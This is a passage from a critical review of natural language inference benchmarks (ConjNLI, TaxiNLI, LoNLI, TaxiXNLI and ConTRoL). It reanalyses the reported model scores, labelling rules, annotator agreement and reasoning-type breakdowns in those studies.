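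Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, found much the same with a different model and template-generated sentences. They studied scalar implicatures, which are conclusions that a speaker suggests without stating them. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo didn't eat all of it, since otherwise the speaker would probably have said "all". Similarly, "or" suggests "not both". One item, shown on Hugging Face, has the premise "These computers or dresses would irritate Veronica" and the hypothesis "These computers and dresses wouldn't both irritate Veronica". It has two gold labels, neutral on the strict logical reading and entailment if one accepts the implicature.

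A large BERT model trained on MNLI treated "and" and "or" as synonyms, predicting that a sentence with either word entailed the same sentence with the other. In logic, the sentence with "and" entails the one with "or", but not the reverse. If "or" means "not both", neither sentence entails the other.

Word overlap alone can't explain this result, because "some" and "all" sentences also differ by a single word, and BERT's answers on those fitted the logical or the suggested reading 91% of the time. It also got practically all the control items right, including direct contradictions such as "some" and "none". BERT seems to have learned how "some" differs from "all" but not how "or" differs from "and".

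### Training RoBERTa on rule-labelled pairs

Hand-labelling enough conjunction examples for training would have cost too much, so Saha and colleagues made 15,000 pairs with the same editing program and labelled them using rules instead of experts. The pairs were divided equally among "and", "or" and "but".

For "and", the rules label a pair as entailment if the edit removes a phrase, neutral if it adds one and contradiction if it replaces one. In a pair on Hugging Face's *conj nli* page, for instance, "created by Trey Parker and Matt Stone" becomes "created by Trey Parker and Thom Yorke", and the label is contradiction. The exceptions are that removing part of a name gives neutral, and removing a phrase from a sentence with a word such as "total", "group" or "combined" gives contradiction.

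The rules for "or" also give entailment when a phrase is removed and neutral when one is added. That would usually be wrong for dates, but Saha and colleagues had noticed that restatements ("64 stories or 711 ft") and sentences like the one about the striker are more common in their data. Unless one of the exceptions applies, the training pairs have the same label whether half of an "and" phrase or half of an "or" phrase is removed, so they could hardly correct the fault that the "either ... or" test had revealed. Saha and colleagues don't report repeating the test after this training.

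Simply continuing to train RoBERTa on the new pairs raised its ConjNLI score a little but lowered its MNLI score by 11 points. Saha and colleagues therefore developed a method they call iterative adversarial fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on all of MNLI.
2. Draw a random sample of MNLI examples with conjunctions, as many as there are rule-labelled pairs.
3. Mix the sample with the rule-labelled pairs and train on the mixture for one pass.
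4. Repeat the last two steps with a fresh sample from MNLI and the same rule-labelled pairs.

The MNLI examples keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, and drawing a new sample each time exposes it to more of them.

Saha and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the data. They ran the premise and hypothesis through a separate BERT model trained to identify semantic roles (who did what to whom, where and when), and gave the final classifier that model's summary of each sentence along with RoBERTa's own. They hoped this would help with pairs like those about the premiere and the Shrine Game, where the label depends on the verb.

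The last four columns in the table give accuracy on parts of the test set:

| Model | MNLI (%) | ConjNLI test (%) | "And" (%) | "Or" (%) | "But" (%) | Several conjunctions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.6 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 81.5 | 65.9 |
| With semantic roles | 87.8 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 60.9 | 81.5 | 66.8 |
| Simple further training | 76.6 | 66.4 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
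| Iterative fine-tuning | 86.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 62.9 |
| Iterative, with semantic roles | 87.1 | 67.1 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Iterative fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.4 points. Using semantic roles raised it by 0.8 points, or eight more correct answers out of 1,000. Combining the two did worse than iterative fine-tuning alone.

The iterative method helped only on sentences with a single conjunction, where accuracy rose from about 65% to 69%. On the 229 items with several conjunctions, accuracy fell by three points (both changes are calculated from the scores in the table). Saha and colleagues blame the parser, which often misidentifies the joined phrases in complicated sentences and so produces faulty training pairs.

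ConjNLI also reports that, among some of the items the new training corrected, 65% were boolean and 35% non-boolean. The paper attributes the larger boolean share to the design of the rules. But boolean items make up about two thirds of the development set, so the training seems to have fixed the two kinds at about the same rate. The corrected non-boolean items involved names or collective uses, which the rules cover.

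Two examples show how closely the model followed these rules. After iterative fine-tuning, RoBERTa correctly answered neutral when the television series "War and Peace" was changed to "War", since an actor can appear in both series. It also answered neutral when "the lead single from their album 'Here and Now'" became the lead single from "Now", but the gold label is contradiction because the single was released from one album. The version that combined semantic roles with iterative fine-tuning got both right.

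All the models wrongly predicted that a sentence about 3,000 people who died of "injuries and disease" after earthquakes entails that 3,000 people died of disease. The 3,000 is a total for both causes, but the sentence has no word like "total" to trigger the rule.

### Could the rules do as well as the model?

Before using the rule-labelled pairs, Saha and colleagues had one annotator check 100 of them, and the annotator agreed with 70 of the labels. The best model got 67.9% of the ConjNLI test set right. A short list of rules, based mainly on whether a phrase had been removed, added or replaced, therefore did about as well as a model with more than a hundred million parameters.

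The figures come from different samples, however, and aren't strictly comparable. Two differences probably made the rules look worse than they would on ConjNLI. The 100 pairs hadn't gone through the grammar check, and ungrammatical hypotheses were one of the main sources of error. Nor had they gone through the step that removes pairs on which two experts disagree. On the other hand, a third of the sample had "but", compared with 13.5% of ConjNLI's test items. RoBERTa did much better on "but" than on the other conjunctions, and if the same is true of the rules, this made them look better. With only 100 pairs, chance could also move the figure by about nine points either way.

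Even so, the rules help explain why the extra training improved accuracy so little. If they are right about 70% of the time, a model that learned them perfectly would score about 70%. RoBERTa came close, with 69.2% on the development set and 67.9% on the test set. The first 12,000 extra pairs raised development accuracy by about four points, the next 3,000 barely raised it, and another 3,000 lowered it slightly.

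To do much better, a model would have to recognise cases that the rules miss, such as the earthquake deaths. That requires information that isn't in the edit, including what the number counts and whether two phrases describe the same thing.

### Why templated "and" was easy to learn

The same training method worked almost perfectly on template-generated sentences with boolean "and". Richardson and colleagues had created this dataset, with 3,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples about who had visited which places. RoBERTa trained only on MNLI got 41.5% of the test examples right. After iterative fine-tuning on a mixture of MNLI and the templated examples, it got 99.8% right and still scored 86.5% on MNLI.

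The names of people and places in the test examples don't appear in the training examples, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But the templates are so regular that it still may not have learned much about "and". For example, "Dustin only visited Portugal and Spain" entails "Dustin didn't visit Germany" and is neutral towards "James didn't visit Spain". A sentence saying that several people "have only visited" one place contradicts the claim that one of them didn't visit it.

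In these examples, matching names is enough to find the label. If the premise doesn't name the person in the hypothesis, the label is neutral. If it names the person but not the place, the label is entailment, and if it names both, the label is contradiction. A model could do this without distinguishing "and" from a comma. The examples also all depend on "only" and "didn't", so RoBERTa's initial 41.5% may reflect trouble with those words as much as with "and".

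Training on 3,000 templated examples gained 58 points on new examples from the same templates, while training on 15,000 rule-labelled pairs gained 2.4 points on ConjNLI, whose sentences come from Wikipedia. The templated examples are correctly labelled by construction, but about three in ten of the rule-assigned labels are wrong. The difference in gains is therefore partly due to the quality of the training data, as well as to the variety of the sentences.

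### Results since 2020

Later scores on ConjNLI need careful interpretation because the expert labels for its test set aren't public. According to Hugging Face, the public files contain the labelled development set, the unlabelled test sentences and the rule-labelled training pairs. Two training pairs also occur in the development set, which is too few to affect any score.

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reports results on a "test" set of 623 items, which is the size of the development set. With one worked example in the prompt, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 47.0%, two points more than always answering "neutral" would score. GPT-4 got 61 of 100 items right. The researchers entered these items by hand in the chat window and noted that GPT-4 didn't reliably answer with one of the three labels. On this evidence, neither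 model did better than RoBERTa did in 2020.

The RoBERTa baseline in the ChatGPT evaluation scored 38.9%, compared with 64.7% for the MNLI-trained RoBERTa in the original ConjNLI paper. The baseline was fine-tuned on each dataset's training set, which for ConjNLI presumably means the rule-labelled pairs. But a model that had learned those rules should have scored close to 70%, so something probably went wrong in training or scoring. Comparison with this baseline therefore makes ChatGPT's result look better than it was.

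ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model, did better after training on a large collection of NLI datasets. The undated model card for tasksource's *ModernBERT base nli* lists 74% accuracy on ConjNLI, probably on the development set, since that is the public part with expert labels. The same model scored 99% on the templated sets from Richardson and colleagues, 96% on HELP and 100% on HANS. Unlike ConjNLI, those datasets all provide training examples whose labels follow from how the examples were constructed.

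*OrLog* (2026) tested language models on a different task from ConjNLI's, deciding whether items matched search queries that combined several conditions. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion handled "A and B" about as well as a system that passed the logical part to a separate program. They fell furthest behind that system on "A or B". The models tended to read "or" as "and", rejecting items that met only one condition. BERT and RoBERTa had shown the same confusion in 2020.

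Newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to have overcome it in short arguments. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, on ten patterns of inference with 20 problems each. The models were nearly perfect on the patterns where formal logic and everyday judgement agree. These include "It must be raining or snowing. Therefore, it must be raining", which drops half of an "or" phrase, and "It is raining. Therefore, it is raining and it is cold", which adds to an "and" phrase. Both inferences are invalid. A model with RoBERTa's habits would correctly reject the second, whose conclusion is longer, but wrongly accept the first, whose conclusion is shorter.

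The reasoning models did worse on problems where logic and everyday judgement differ. In the standard logic of obligation, for example, a duty to tell the truth entails a duty to tell the truth or lie, which sounds absurd. Every model that Ozeki and colleagues tested gave the everyday answer to problems like this less than half the time. The models did better on free choice, where people accept a conclusion that does not follow in standard logic, as in "You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake".

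Telling the models to use common sense moved them only partly towards everyday answers. Where the formal and everyday answers differ, the gpt-oss models still gave the formal one about as often as the everyday one. When told to think step by step, some models without reasoning training matched everyday judgements more often than reasoning models built on the same base.

A model with this preference for formal logic would lose points on ConjNLI. Under the rule that Saha and colleagues based on their data, "He can play as a striker or a midfielder" entails "He can play as a striker", which doesn't follow in standard logic. But ConjNLI also requires exact readings that everyday speakers would relax, such as rejecting "9 minutes" as the running time of a recording that lasts 9 minutes and 9 seconds. A model that consistently followed either formal logic or everyday usage would therefore get some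 items wrong, however well it understood the conjunctions.

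## What does TaxiNLI show about the reasoning that MNLI requires?

TaxiNLI annotates existing MNLI pairs with the kinds of reasoning they require, whereas HELP, MED and ConjNLI consist of items built to test a kind of inference. Joshi and colleagues chose about 1,000 pairs from each of MNLI's ten genres, with nearly equal numbers of the three labels. Of the 10,071 pairs, 7,728 come from MNLI's development data, which models aren't trained on.

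### Fifteen types in three groups

Three of the 15 types are linguistic, meaning that the answer can be found from the wording. In a lexical item, the premise and hypothesis differ only by a few added, removed or replaced words. In a syntactic item, the hypothesis paraphrases the premise or part of it. In a factivity item, the premise presupposes something. For example, "Anakin found the Death Star" presupposes that the Death Star exists.

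Two types are about knowledge. "World" covers facts about particular people, places and events, and "taxonomic" covers what kind of thing something is.

The other ten types are logical. Most of the examples below come from the annotators' instructions, some in shortened form:

| Type | The answer depends on | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Not", "no" and similar words | Laurie has visited Nephi | Laurie didn't visit Nephi | Contradiction |
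| Boolean | "And" or "or" | Jar Jar, R2D2 and Padme only visited Anakin's house | Jar Jar didn't visit Anakin's shop | Entailment |
| Quantifier | "Every", "some" and similar words | Everyone visited Anakin's home | Padme didn't visit Anakin's home | Contradiction |
| Conditional | "If" | It's raining, and if it rains, the match is off | The match is off | Entailment |
| Comparative | A comparison | John is taller than Gordon, and Mitchell is as tall as John | Gordon is taller than Mitchell | Contradiction |
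| Relational | How people or things are related | Jack and his son went to the circus | Jack and a stranger went to the circus | Contradiction |
| Spatial | Where things are | Jack was to the right of Jim, and Jim to the right of John | John was to the left of Jack | Entailment |
| Temporal | When things happen | Jack was at the shop from 8:00 to 10:00 | Jack was at the shop at 9:30 | Entailment |
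| Causal | Causes, effects and intentions | X shot Y | Y is hurt | Entailment |
| Coreference | Who or what a word refers to | Jane avoided Janette because she didn't want to talk to her | Jane didn't want to talk to Janette | Entailment |

Joshi and colleagues left out counting and arithmetic because they found very few examples of either in a pilot study of SNLI and MNLI. An item can have several reasoning types, and the average is 1.6 per item. A type applies only if the answer depends on it, so an item that merely contains "not" doesn't count as a negation item.

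TaxiNLI uses "logical" broadly enough to include guessing someone's motives, which has little to do with formal logic. The boundaries between types also aren't sharp. The paper's examples of relational reasoning include an MNLI pair that changes "my sister" to "my sibling". An annotator could also call that lexical, because it replaces one word with another, or taxonomic, because a sister is a kind of sibling.

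### How annotators marked the types

In the pilot, an annotator worked from a manual that defined every type, and found it long and confusing. Joshi and colleagues replaced it with a questionnaire and trained two annotators individually. For entailments and contradictions, the annotators went through these steps:

1. Decide whether the hypothesis is true, false or impossible to judge, and whether this takes knowledge from outside the premise.
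2. If it does, say whether the knowledge is about particular facts or about kinds of things.
3. Say whether the answer required reasoning, knowledge of words and paraphrases, or both.
4. Mark any relational, spatial, temporal, causal or coreference reasoning.
5. Mark any logical words that mattered, such as "not", "or", "every" or "if".
6. Mark whether the texts differ by a few words, paraphrase each other or share an assumed fact.

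Neutral pairs needed a separate procedure because the hypothesis often has little to do with the premise. The annotators, who knew that these pairs were neutral, first answered whether the premise and hypothesis had the same general topic, then the same subject, and then the same object. If the subjects differed, the annotators marked no types.

In the data released by Joshi and colleagues, 3,087 of the 3,201 neutral pairs are marked as having the same topic, 877 the same subject and 2,843 the same object. But annotators were supposed to answer the question about objects only if they had answered yes to the one about subjects, so the last two figures are probably swapped.

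### Which types are common in MNLI

K, Sathe and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*, give counts for the whole dataset, with some of the types combined. The percentages add up to more than 100 because items can have several types:

| Type | Items | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 2,877 | 29% |
| Lexical | 2,724 | 27% |
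| Causal | 2,353 | 23% |
| Relational, spatial, temporal or coreference | 2,038 | 20% |
| Quantifier, conditional or comparative | 1,791 | 18% |
| Factivity | 1,648 | 16% |
| Boolean | 1,601 | 16% |
| Negation | 1,376 | 14% |
| World or taxonomic | 602 | 6% |

The labels are spread unevenly across the types. A large share of syntactic items are entailments, and a large share of negation items are contradictions. Many neutral pairs are causal, because workers often wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding a motive that the premise doesn't confirm. In one such hypothesis, Nelson targets Roosevelt "in order to gain political favor".

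The count of 19 taxonomic items (nine entailments, seven contradictions and three neutral pairs) comes from the paper's first version (September 2020). The combined total of 602 for world and taxonomic knowledge is consistent with that count but doesn't confirm it.

Whatever the exact count, it probably understates how often MNLI items depend on knowing what kind of thing something is. The instructions excluded pairs where one name contains the other, such as "green snake" and "snake". Annotators also had to decide first that the answer required outside knowledge. Few people would think of "dogs are animals" as outside knowledge, and annotators could mark such a pair as lexical instead.

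### What models got right in 2020

Joshi and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. Naive Bayes, a classifier that ignores word order, scored 51.5% on the matched development set. ESIM scored 72.3%, BERT 84.7% and RoBERTa-large 92.3%.

The improvement from Naive Bayes to BERT was largest on lexical and syntactic items. ESIM showed a similar pattern, with almost no improvement on some types, such as relational. RoBERTa did much better than Naive Bayes and ESIM, though the margin varied by type. BERT's estimated accuracy dropped sharply on taxonomic items, but there were at most 19 of these, so a few answers could account for the drop.

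Because items can have several types, a low score on one type may really be due to another. Joshi and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to estimate how each type affects the probability p that BERT answers correctly when the other types stay the same:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁t₁ + … + b₁₅t₁₅ + c₁ × (length of premise) + c₂ × (length of hypothesis)

Each t is 1 if the item has the corresponding type and 0 if not. A positive b means BERT is more likely to be right on items of that type. Linear discriminant analysis served as a comparison.

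Joshi and colleagues conclude that syntactic, negation and spatial items were easier for BERT, while causal, conditional, relational and coreference items were harder. Of these seven types, only syntactic, negation and causal had statistically significant coefficients in the logistic regression, so the evidence for the other four is weaker. The boolean and world coefficients were also significant. They also say length doesn't matter much, although one of the two length coefficients was significant at the 1% level.

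### Easy reasoning or a predictable label?

BERT's success on negation items may have little to do with understanding negation, because a model could get many of these items right by answering "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears. Such words are easy to spot. K and colleagues found "not" 543 times in the 1,376 negation items, "no" about 300 times and "never" 172 times.

Joshi and colleagues note that lexical and syntactic items, on which accuracy was high, also have a high proportion of a single label. But the regression doesn't include the gold label, so it can't separate the effect of a type from that of its most common label. Adding the label to the regression would help, as would scoring a hypothesis-only model on each type or separately scoring the negation items that are entailments.

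The same problem affects the paper's evidence from the models' internal vectors. Joshi and colleagues plotted BERT's and RoBERTa's vectors for each item as points on a plane using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. Lexical items formed a cluster by the second layer. Several other types separated at about the same layer as the three labels did, the sixth in BERT and the nineteenth in RoBERTa. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models implicitly capture the types. But in the later layers almost all the syntactic items lay among the entailments, so for that type the plot may only show that the models separate items by label.

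Predictable labels don't explain everything. Causal items include many neutral pairs with a typical cue, the purpose clause, and BERT still found them hard.

### How well the two annotators agreed

Both annotators marked the same 600 pairs, which makes it possible to check how reliable the types are. One measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

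One measure of agreement between the annotators is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Its average over the types was 0.226. The other measure divides the number of types that both annotators marked on an item by the number that at least one marked. If each annotator marks two types and they share one, the overlap is one third. The average was 0.241.

Joshi and colleagues call this "reasonable" agreement, which seems generous. The two annotators typically disagreed about most of the types on an item, even though they had the same training and their inference answers matched MNLI's gold labels 86.7% of the time. Agreement was especially low for syntactic, relational and world items. Rarity doesn't explain the low agreement on syntactic items, since syntactic is the most common type, although kappa can be low for rare types even when annotators seldom disagree.

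Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people can reach the same answer in different ways. For this reason, *LiTEx* (2025) classifies the explanations that people give for NLI labels. K and colleagues found an example when speakers of other languages marked translated items. The English annotator had used world knowledge to see that "I'm from New York" conflicts with "I'm from Texas", while the Swahili annotator had thought about the distance between the two places and marked the item as spatial. The marked reasoning type therefore records how one person solved an item, and a model may solve it differently.

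Random annotation errors would make the reasoning types look closer in difficulty than they are. But the errors may not be random, and an annotator who tended to choose "causal" for confusing items, for instance, would make causal reasoning look harder than it is.

### Can a lack of training data explain the low scores?

Joshi and colleagues argue that the low scores on TaxiNLI can't be explained simply by a lack of data or an unnatural distribution, because its items come from MNLI, a dataset on which the models were trained. Failures on a specially built test set such as HANS are more open to that explanation, since the models may never have seen sentences like those in it.

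They are right about the distribution, since nobody wrote or edited these sentences to make a model fail. Whether lack of data can explain the errors depends on the type of reasoning. If MNLI's training set has the same mix of types as TaxiNLI, it contains about 90,000 causal items, so BERT's trouble with them can't be due to having seen too few. But it would contain only about 740 taxonomic items. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that MNLI doesn't adequately represent relational, spatial and taxonomic reasoning.

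A common type of reasoning can also include rare kinds of inference, such as the downward inferences that BERT handled better after training on HELP. A model can therefore lack relevant training examples even when the dataset is familiar.

Some of the gold labels may also be wrong. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, a 2022 paper, classifies why annotators choose different labels. In about one in eight of the items it examines, the only reason for disagreement was uncertainty about whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Some of the coreference items on which BERT was marked wrong may involve the same uncertainty.

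### Testing one type at a time with templates

Two members of the TaxiNLI team later helped build test sets that avoid some of these problems. Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, wrote 194 sentence templates and filled them with different names, jobs and places to make about 184,000 items. They followed CheckList, a method for testing language software one ability at a time. Each template mainly targets one of 17 types. These are TaxiNLI's types, with factivity widened to presupposition, plus numerical reasoning and implicature.

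BERT averaged 59.4% on these items and RoBERTa 68.2%, compared with 84.5% and 90.2% on MNLI. The ranking of types differs from the one in TaxiNLI:

| Type | BERT in TaxiNLI | Templates | BERT on templates (%) | RoBERTa on templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Easier | 8 | 96 | 100 |
| Negation | Easier | 7 | 67 | 67 |
| Spatial | Easier | 8 | 53 | 36 |
| Causal | Harder | 6 | 70 | 93 |
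| Relational | Harder | 3 | 71 | 79 |
| Coreference | Harder | 8 | 59 | 74 |
| Conditional | Harder | 2 | 52 | 82 |

Spatial and causal items have swapped ranks, probably because the templates test different things from the MNLI items in the same categories. A typical causal template has the premise "Katherine taught science to Nancy" and the hypothesis "Nancy learnt science from Katherine". That requires knowing how "teach" and "learn" are related, while many of MNLI's causal items are about motives. The spatial templates include compass directions and comparisons of distance. Some types also have only two or three templates, so their scores depend heavily on which ones the researchers wrote.

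The templates confirm the suspicion about negation. The premise "Margaret and Robert are from America and Russia respectively" entails that Margaret is not from Russia, but RoBERTa tended to label hypotheses like this "contradiction", apparently because of the "not".

Sometimes even an irrelevant word changed the answer. "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" contradicts "Stephen is a dancer", and the same is true for any other job. With men's names, BERT got 0% of such items right when the job was "engineer" and 92% when it was "professor", a difference that an average over all jobs would hide.

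Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) expanded the set to 363 templates and 363,000 items in *LoNLI*. They criticised TaxiNLI for not controlling biases it may have inherited from MNLI, and in their own set they balanced entailments and contradictions across most of the keywords they checked. Two annotators who labelled five items from each template agreed closely (kappa 0.81), though choosing among three labels is easier than marking types. The best of five models scored 71.1%. The averages for BERT and RoBERTa are identical to those for the smaller set, so at least some of the reported scores may not come from the full LoNLI.

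In another experiment, RoBERTa models were trained on part of LoNLI and tested on the rest. A model already trained on MNLI needed only 1% of the data to reach 100% accuracy on every type except implicature, numerical, quantifier and taxonomic. With 2%, a model without MNLI training also got close to 100%. Since 1% is about ten examples per template, the models probably learned the templates more than the reasoning.

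When Tarunesh and colleagues left one type out of training, accuracy on that type averaged only 65% without MNLI training and 70% with it. They conclude that most types require something that models don't learn from the others. But training on a single other type raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points on numerical items and 10 on spatial items, although the training items had almost no relevant content. The researchers attribute these gains to accidental patterns in the data, so templates don't remove surface cues entirely.

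### Do the types behave the same way in other languages?

K and colleagues used Bing to translate TaxiNLI into nine languages, creating TaxiXNLI. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English MNLI and measured how much less accurate each was in other languages than in English.

XLM-R lost 8.1 points on negation, the smallest loss for any type, and between 8.8 and 12.7 on the others. K and colleagues suggest that negation carries over well because most languages mark it with a few standard words that a model can match to "not" and "no". Swahili, which builds negation into the verb ("Siimbi" means "I am not singing"), was an exception. This fits the idea that models rely on negation words as cues, though a model that understood negation would also need to recognise them. A type can also be hard and still show a small loss. XLM-R lost only 8.8 points on causal items, but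 if its English score on them was low, as BERT's was, there was less room for it to drop.

The translations are a weak point. Native speakers checked 200 items in each of three languages and judged 37% of the Swahili pairs to be fully garbled. The reasoning types they marked also matched the English ones poorly, with F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.25. Bad translations and differences in how people reasoned each explain part of the mismatch.

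K and colleagues therefore also marked selected types on 1,435 items from XNLI, an existing multilingual dataset. Negation again transferred well except in Swahili, so Bing's translation errors can't fully explain the exception. For causal reasoning, a few training examples in the target language improved XLM-R's accuracy on the translated items, but much of that gain disappeared on the XNLI items. The annotated XNLI set has only 61 causal items, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the model may have learned something specific to the translated items rather than how to reason better about causes.

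## What does ConTRoL add by using long exam passages?

In HELP, MED, ConjNLI and TaxiNLI, the premise is usually a single sentence. In ConTRoL it is a passage of one or more paragraphs, so a model has to find the relevant facts, and often combine several, before it can judge the hypothesis.

### From exam questions to labelled pairs

Liu and colleagues collected the questions from public websites that offer practice tests for the Police Initial Recruitment Test, two medical admission tests (the MCAT and the UCAT) and the verbal aptitude tests that companies use in hiring. Each passage covers a subject such as economics, health or the weather and comes with several statements for the candidate to judge. These statements became the hypotheses.

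Without duplicates, ConTRoL has 8,325 pairs, or about four hypotheses per passage. Premises average 452 words, but their lengths vary widely. In 4,154 pairs the premise is a single paragraph, averaging 148 words, and in the other 4,171 it has several paragraphs and averages 757 words. The hypotheses average 12 words.

Liu and colleagues report that hypotheses share few words with their passages, with an overlap of 4.9% for entailments, 4.2% for neutral pairs and 5.5% for contradictions. They take this as a sign that matching words won't solve the dataset. But if they measured overlap as a share of the passage, it would be low even if the passage contained every word of the hypothesis, because a 12-word hypothesis is only 8% the length of a 148-word passage and under 2% the length of a 757-word one. The similarity of the three figures is better evidence, since overlap can only help a model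 if it differs between labels.

### The television-shows example

One premise describes ten new television shows that started in September: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news-magazine shows. By January only seven were still on the air, and five of those were sitcoms. The first hypothesis is that at least one of the cancelled shows was an hour-long drama. It follows in three steps:

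1. Ten shows started and seven remained, so three were cancelled.
2. All five sitcoms remained, so the three cancelled shows were dramas or news-magazine shows.
3. There were only two news-magazine shows, so at least one of the three was a drama.

The passage doesn't mention a cancelled drama, so a model can't find this answer by looking for a matching sentence.

Another hypothesis is that viewers prefer sitcoms to hour-long dramas. Its gold label is neutral, because the passage gives no reason for the cancellations. A reader who assumes that the surviving shows were the popular ones would get this wrong.

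The remaining hypothesis, that no hour-long drama stayed on the air, has the gold label contradiction. But two of the seven surviving shows were not sitcoms, and both could have been news-magazine shows, which would make the hypothesis true. The label should therefore be neutral. Lakshya Education, an exam-preparation site, uses the same passage in a multiple-choice question and says in its solution only that two of the remaining shows "could possibly be dramas".

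### What models scored in 2020

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on ConTRoL's training set and tested them on 804 items. The models included Longformer, which is designed for long documents, and BART, a language model pretrained to restore corrupted text. All of them are far weaker than current models, so their scores are now mainly useful for understanding the dataset.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy (%) |
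|---|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral" | None | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa | ConTRoL | 45.9 |
| BERT, smaller version | ConTRoL | 47.4 |
| Longformer | ConTRoL | 49.9 |
| BERT, larger version | ConTRoL | 50.6 |
| BART | ConTRoL | 56.3 |
| BART | SNLI, MNLI and Adversarial NLI | 45.0 |
| BART | SNLI, MNLI and Adversarial NLI, then ConTRoL | 61.0 |
| People | None | 87.1 |

The paper doesn't give the majority baseline in the first row. It is calculated from the models' scores on each label, which fit a test set of 242 entailments, 327 neutral items and 235 contradictions. Reading those scores correctly requires regrouping the columns in the published table, because the models' F1 scores match their precision and recall only if the first three columns are precision for the three labels, the next three are recall and the last three are F1.

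With the columns in the right order, the results show that the models did better on some labels than on others, whereas Liu and colleagues thought they did equally well on all three. BART got 63% of the neutral items right but only 44% of the entailments.

BART did best when it was trained on the other inference datasets first, which gave it 37 more correct answers. The regrouped scores show that it got 50 more neutral items right, but five fewer entailments and eight fewer contradictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that general knowledge from the older datasets helps on ConTRoL. But the main effect seems to have been that BART answered "neutral" more often (416 times, up from 306), which helps when neutral is the most common label. Its other answers did become more reliable. When it answered "entailment", it was right 63% of the time, up from 50%.

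### Is the human ceiling really 94.4%?

Two postgraduate students and two people with PhDs answered 300 of the test items, and the 87.1% is their average. Liu and colleagues also give a "ceiling" of 94.4%, which is the share of items that at least one of the four got right. They use this ceiling as the human score when they compare ConTRoL with other benchmarks.

That is a very generous rule. Someone who guesses among three answers is wrong two thirds of the time, so the chance that at least one of four guessers is right is

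1 − (2/3)⁴ = 1 − 16/81 ≈ 80%

The average of 87.1% is therefore the fairer comparison. It puts the best model 26 points behind people instead of 33.

All four people disagreed with the gold label on the other 5.6% of items, about 17 of the 300. If each person were wrong 13% of the time and their errors were independent, even one such item would be unlikely. Either those items are unusually hard or some of their gold labels are wrong.

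The reported human scores are inconsistent. Recall is above 90% for each of the three labels, but overall accuracy is given as 87.1%, which is impossible because accuracy must lie between the lowest and highest recall. Liu and colleagues say that people struggled with neutral items because they brought in outside knowledge, but reported recall was slightly higher for neutral items (91.2%) than for contradictions (90.9%). Whichever figures are right, people did far better than the models.

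### Five types of reasoning

Liu and colleagues sorted the test items by hand into five types:

| Type | What a reader has to do | Share of test items (%) | BERT (%) | BART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreferential | Keep track of which expressions refer to the same thing | 26.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Analytical | Apply a set of facts and rules to a new case | 12.8 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| Temporal and mathematical | Put events in order or calculate | 12.4 | 56.4 | 57.3 |
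| Verbal logical | Assess an argument in ordinary language | 36.2 | 40.8 | 43.2 |
| Information integration | Combine facts from several paragraphs | 32.6 | 40.1 | 43.4 |

BERT's scores on the last two types are close to 40.7%, the score for always answering "neutral" on the whole test set. BERT may have learned little more about these two types than which label is most common, although the share of neutral items may differ between types.

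The type names don't mean the same thing across datasets. Coreference was the easiest type for BERT in ConTRoL, while TaxiNLI listed it among the harder ones. "Logical" is also a much vaguer category in ConTRoL than in TaxiNLI, where annotators had to say whether a negation, a quantifier or a conditional mattered to the answer.

There is also some doubt about how Liu and colleagues sorted the items. They say they counted an item with several types only under the most significant one, yet the shares add up to 120%, so they must have counted some items twice. BART beat BERT by 5.7 points overall but by at most 3.3 on any one type. That can't happen if each item has exactly one type, because the overall lead would then be an average of the leads on the five types. The large gap between coreferential and logical items is probably real, but small differences between types don't mean much.

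### Long passages or hard reasoning?

Accuracy fell as passages got longer. BART scored about 65% on passages under 500 words and 40% on those over 3,000. BERT scored 51.2% on single-paragraph items and 40.3% on multi-paragraph ones. The average of BERT's two scores is below its overall score, perhaps because Liu and colleagues ran separate experiments on the two sets of items. They conclude that ConTRoL depends heavily on reasoning across a whole passage.

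A simpler explanation is that much of the text in the longer passages never reached the models. All of them except Longformer could process at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 400 English words. The average multi-paragraph premise has 757 words, so nearly half of it would be missing. BART would have received less than a seventh of a passage of over 3,000 words. Better reasoning would not have helped if the missing part contained the facts needed to answer.

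The same limit affects the comparison between types. Information integration items require several paragraphs by definition, so they tend to have the long passages that the models couldn't read in full. BERT scored 40.1% on them, almost the same as its 40.3% on multi-paragraph items in general, so its low score may have nothing to do with combining facts.

Longformer could process 3,000 tokens, enough for almost all of the text in most passages. It still scored only 49.9%, less than BART, so access to the text was evidently not enough. But the two models also differ in pretraining, so a fairer comparison is with RoBERTa, which Longformer is based on. Longformer scored four points higher than RoBERTa, a difference of 32 items, which may partly reflect the longer input. To separate the effect of length from that of reasoning, researchers could cut each passage down to the relevant sentences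 and measure how much accuracy improves.

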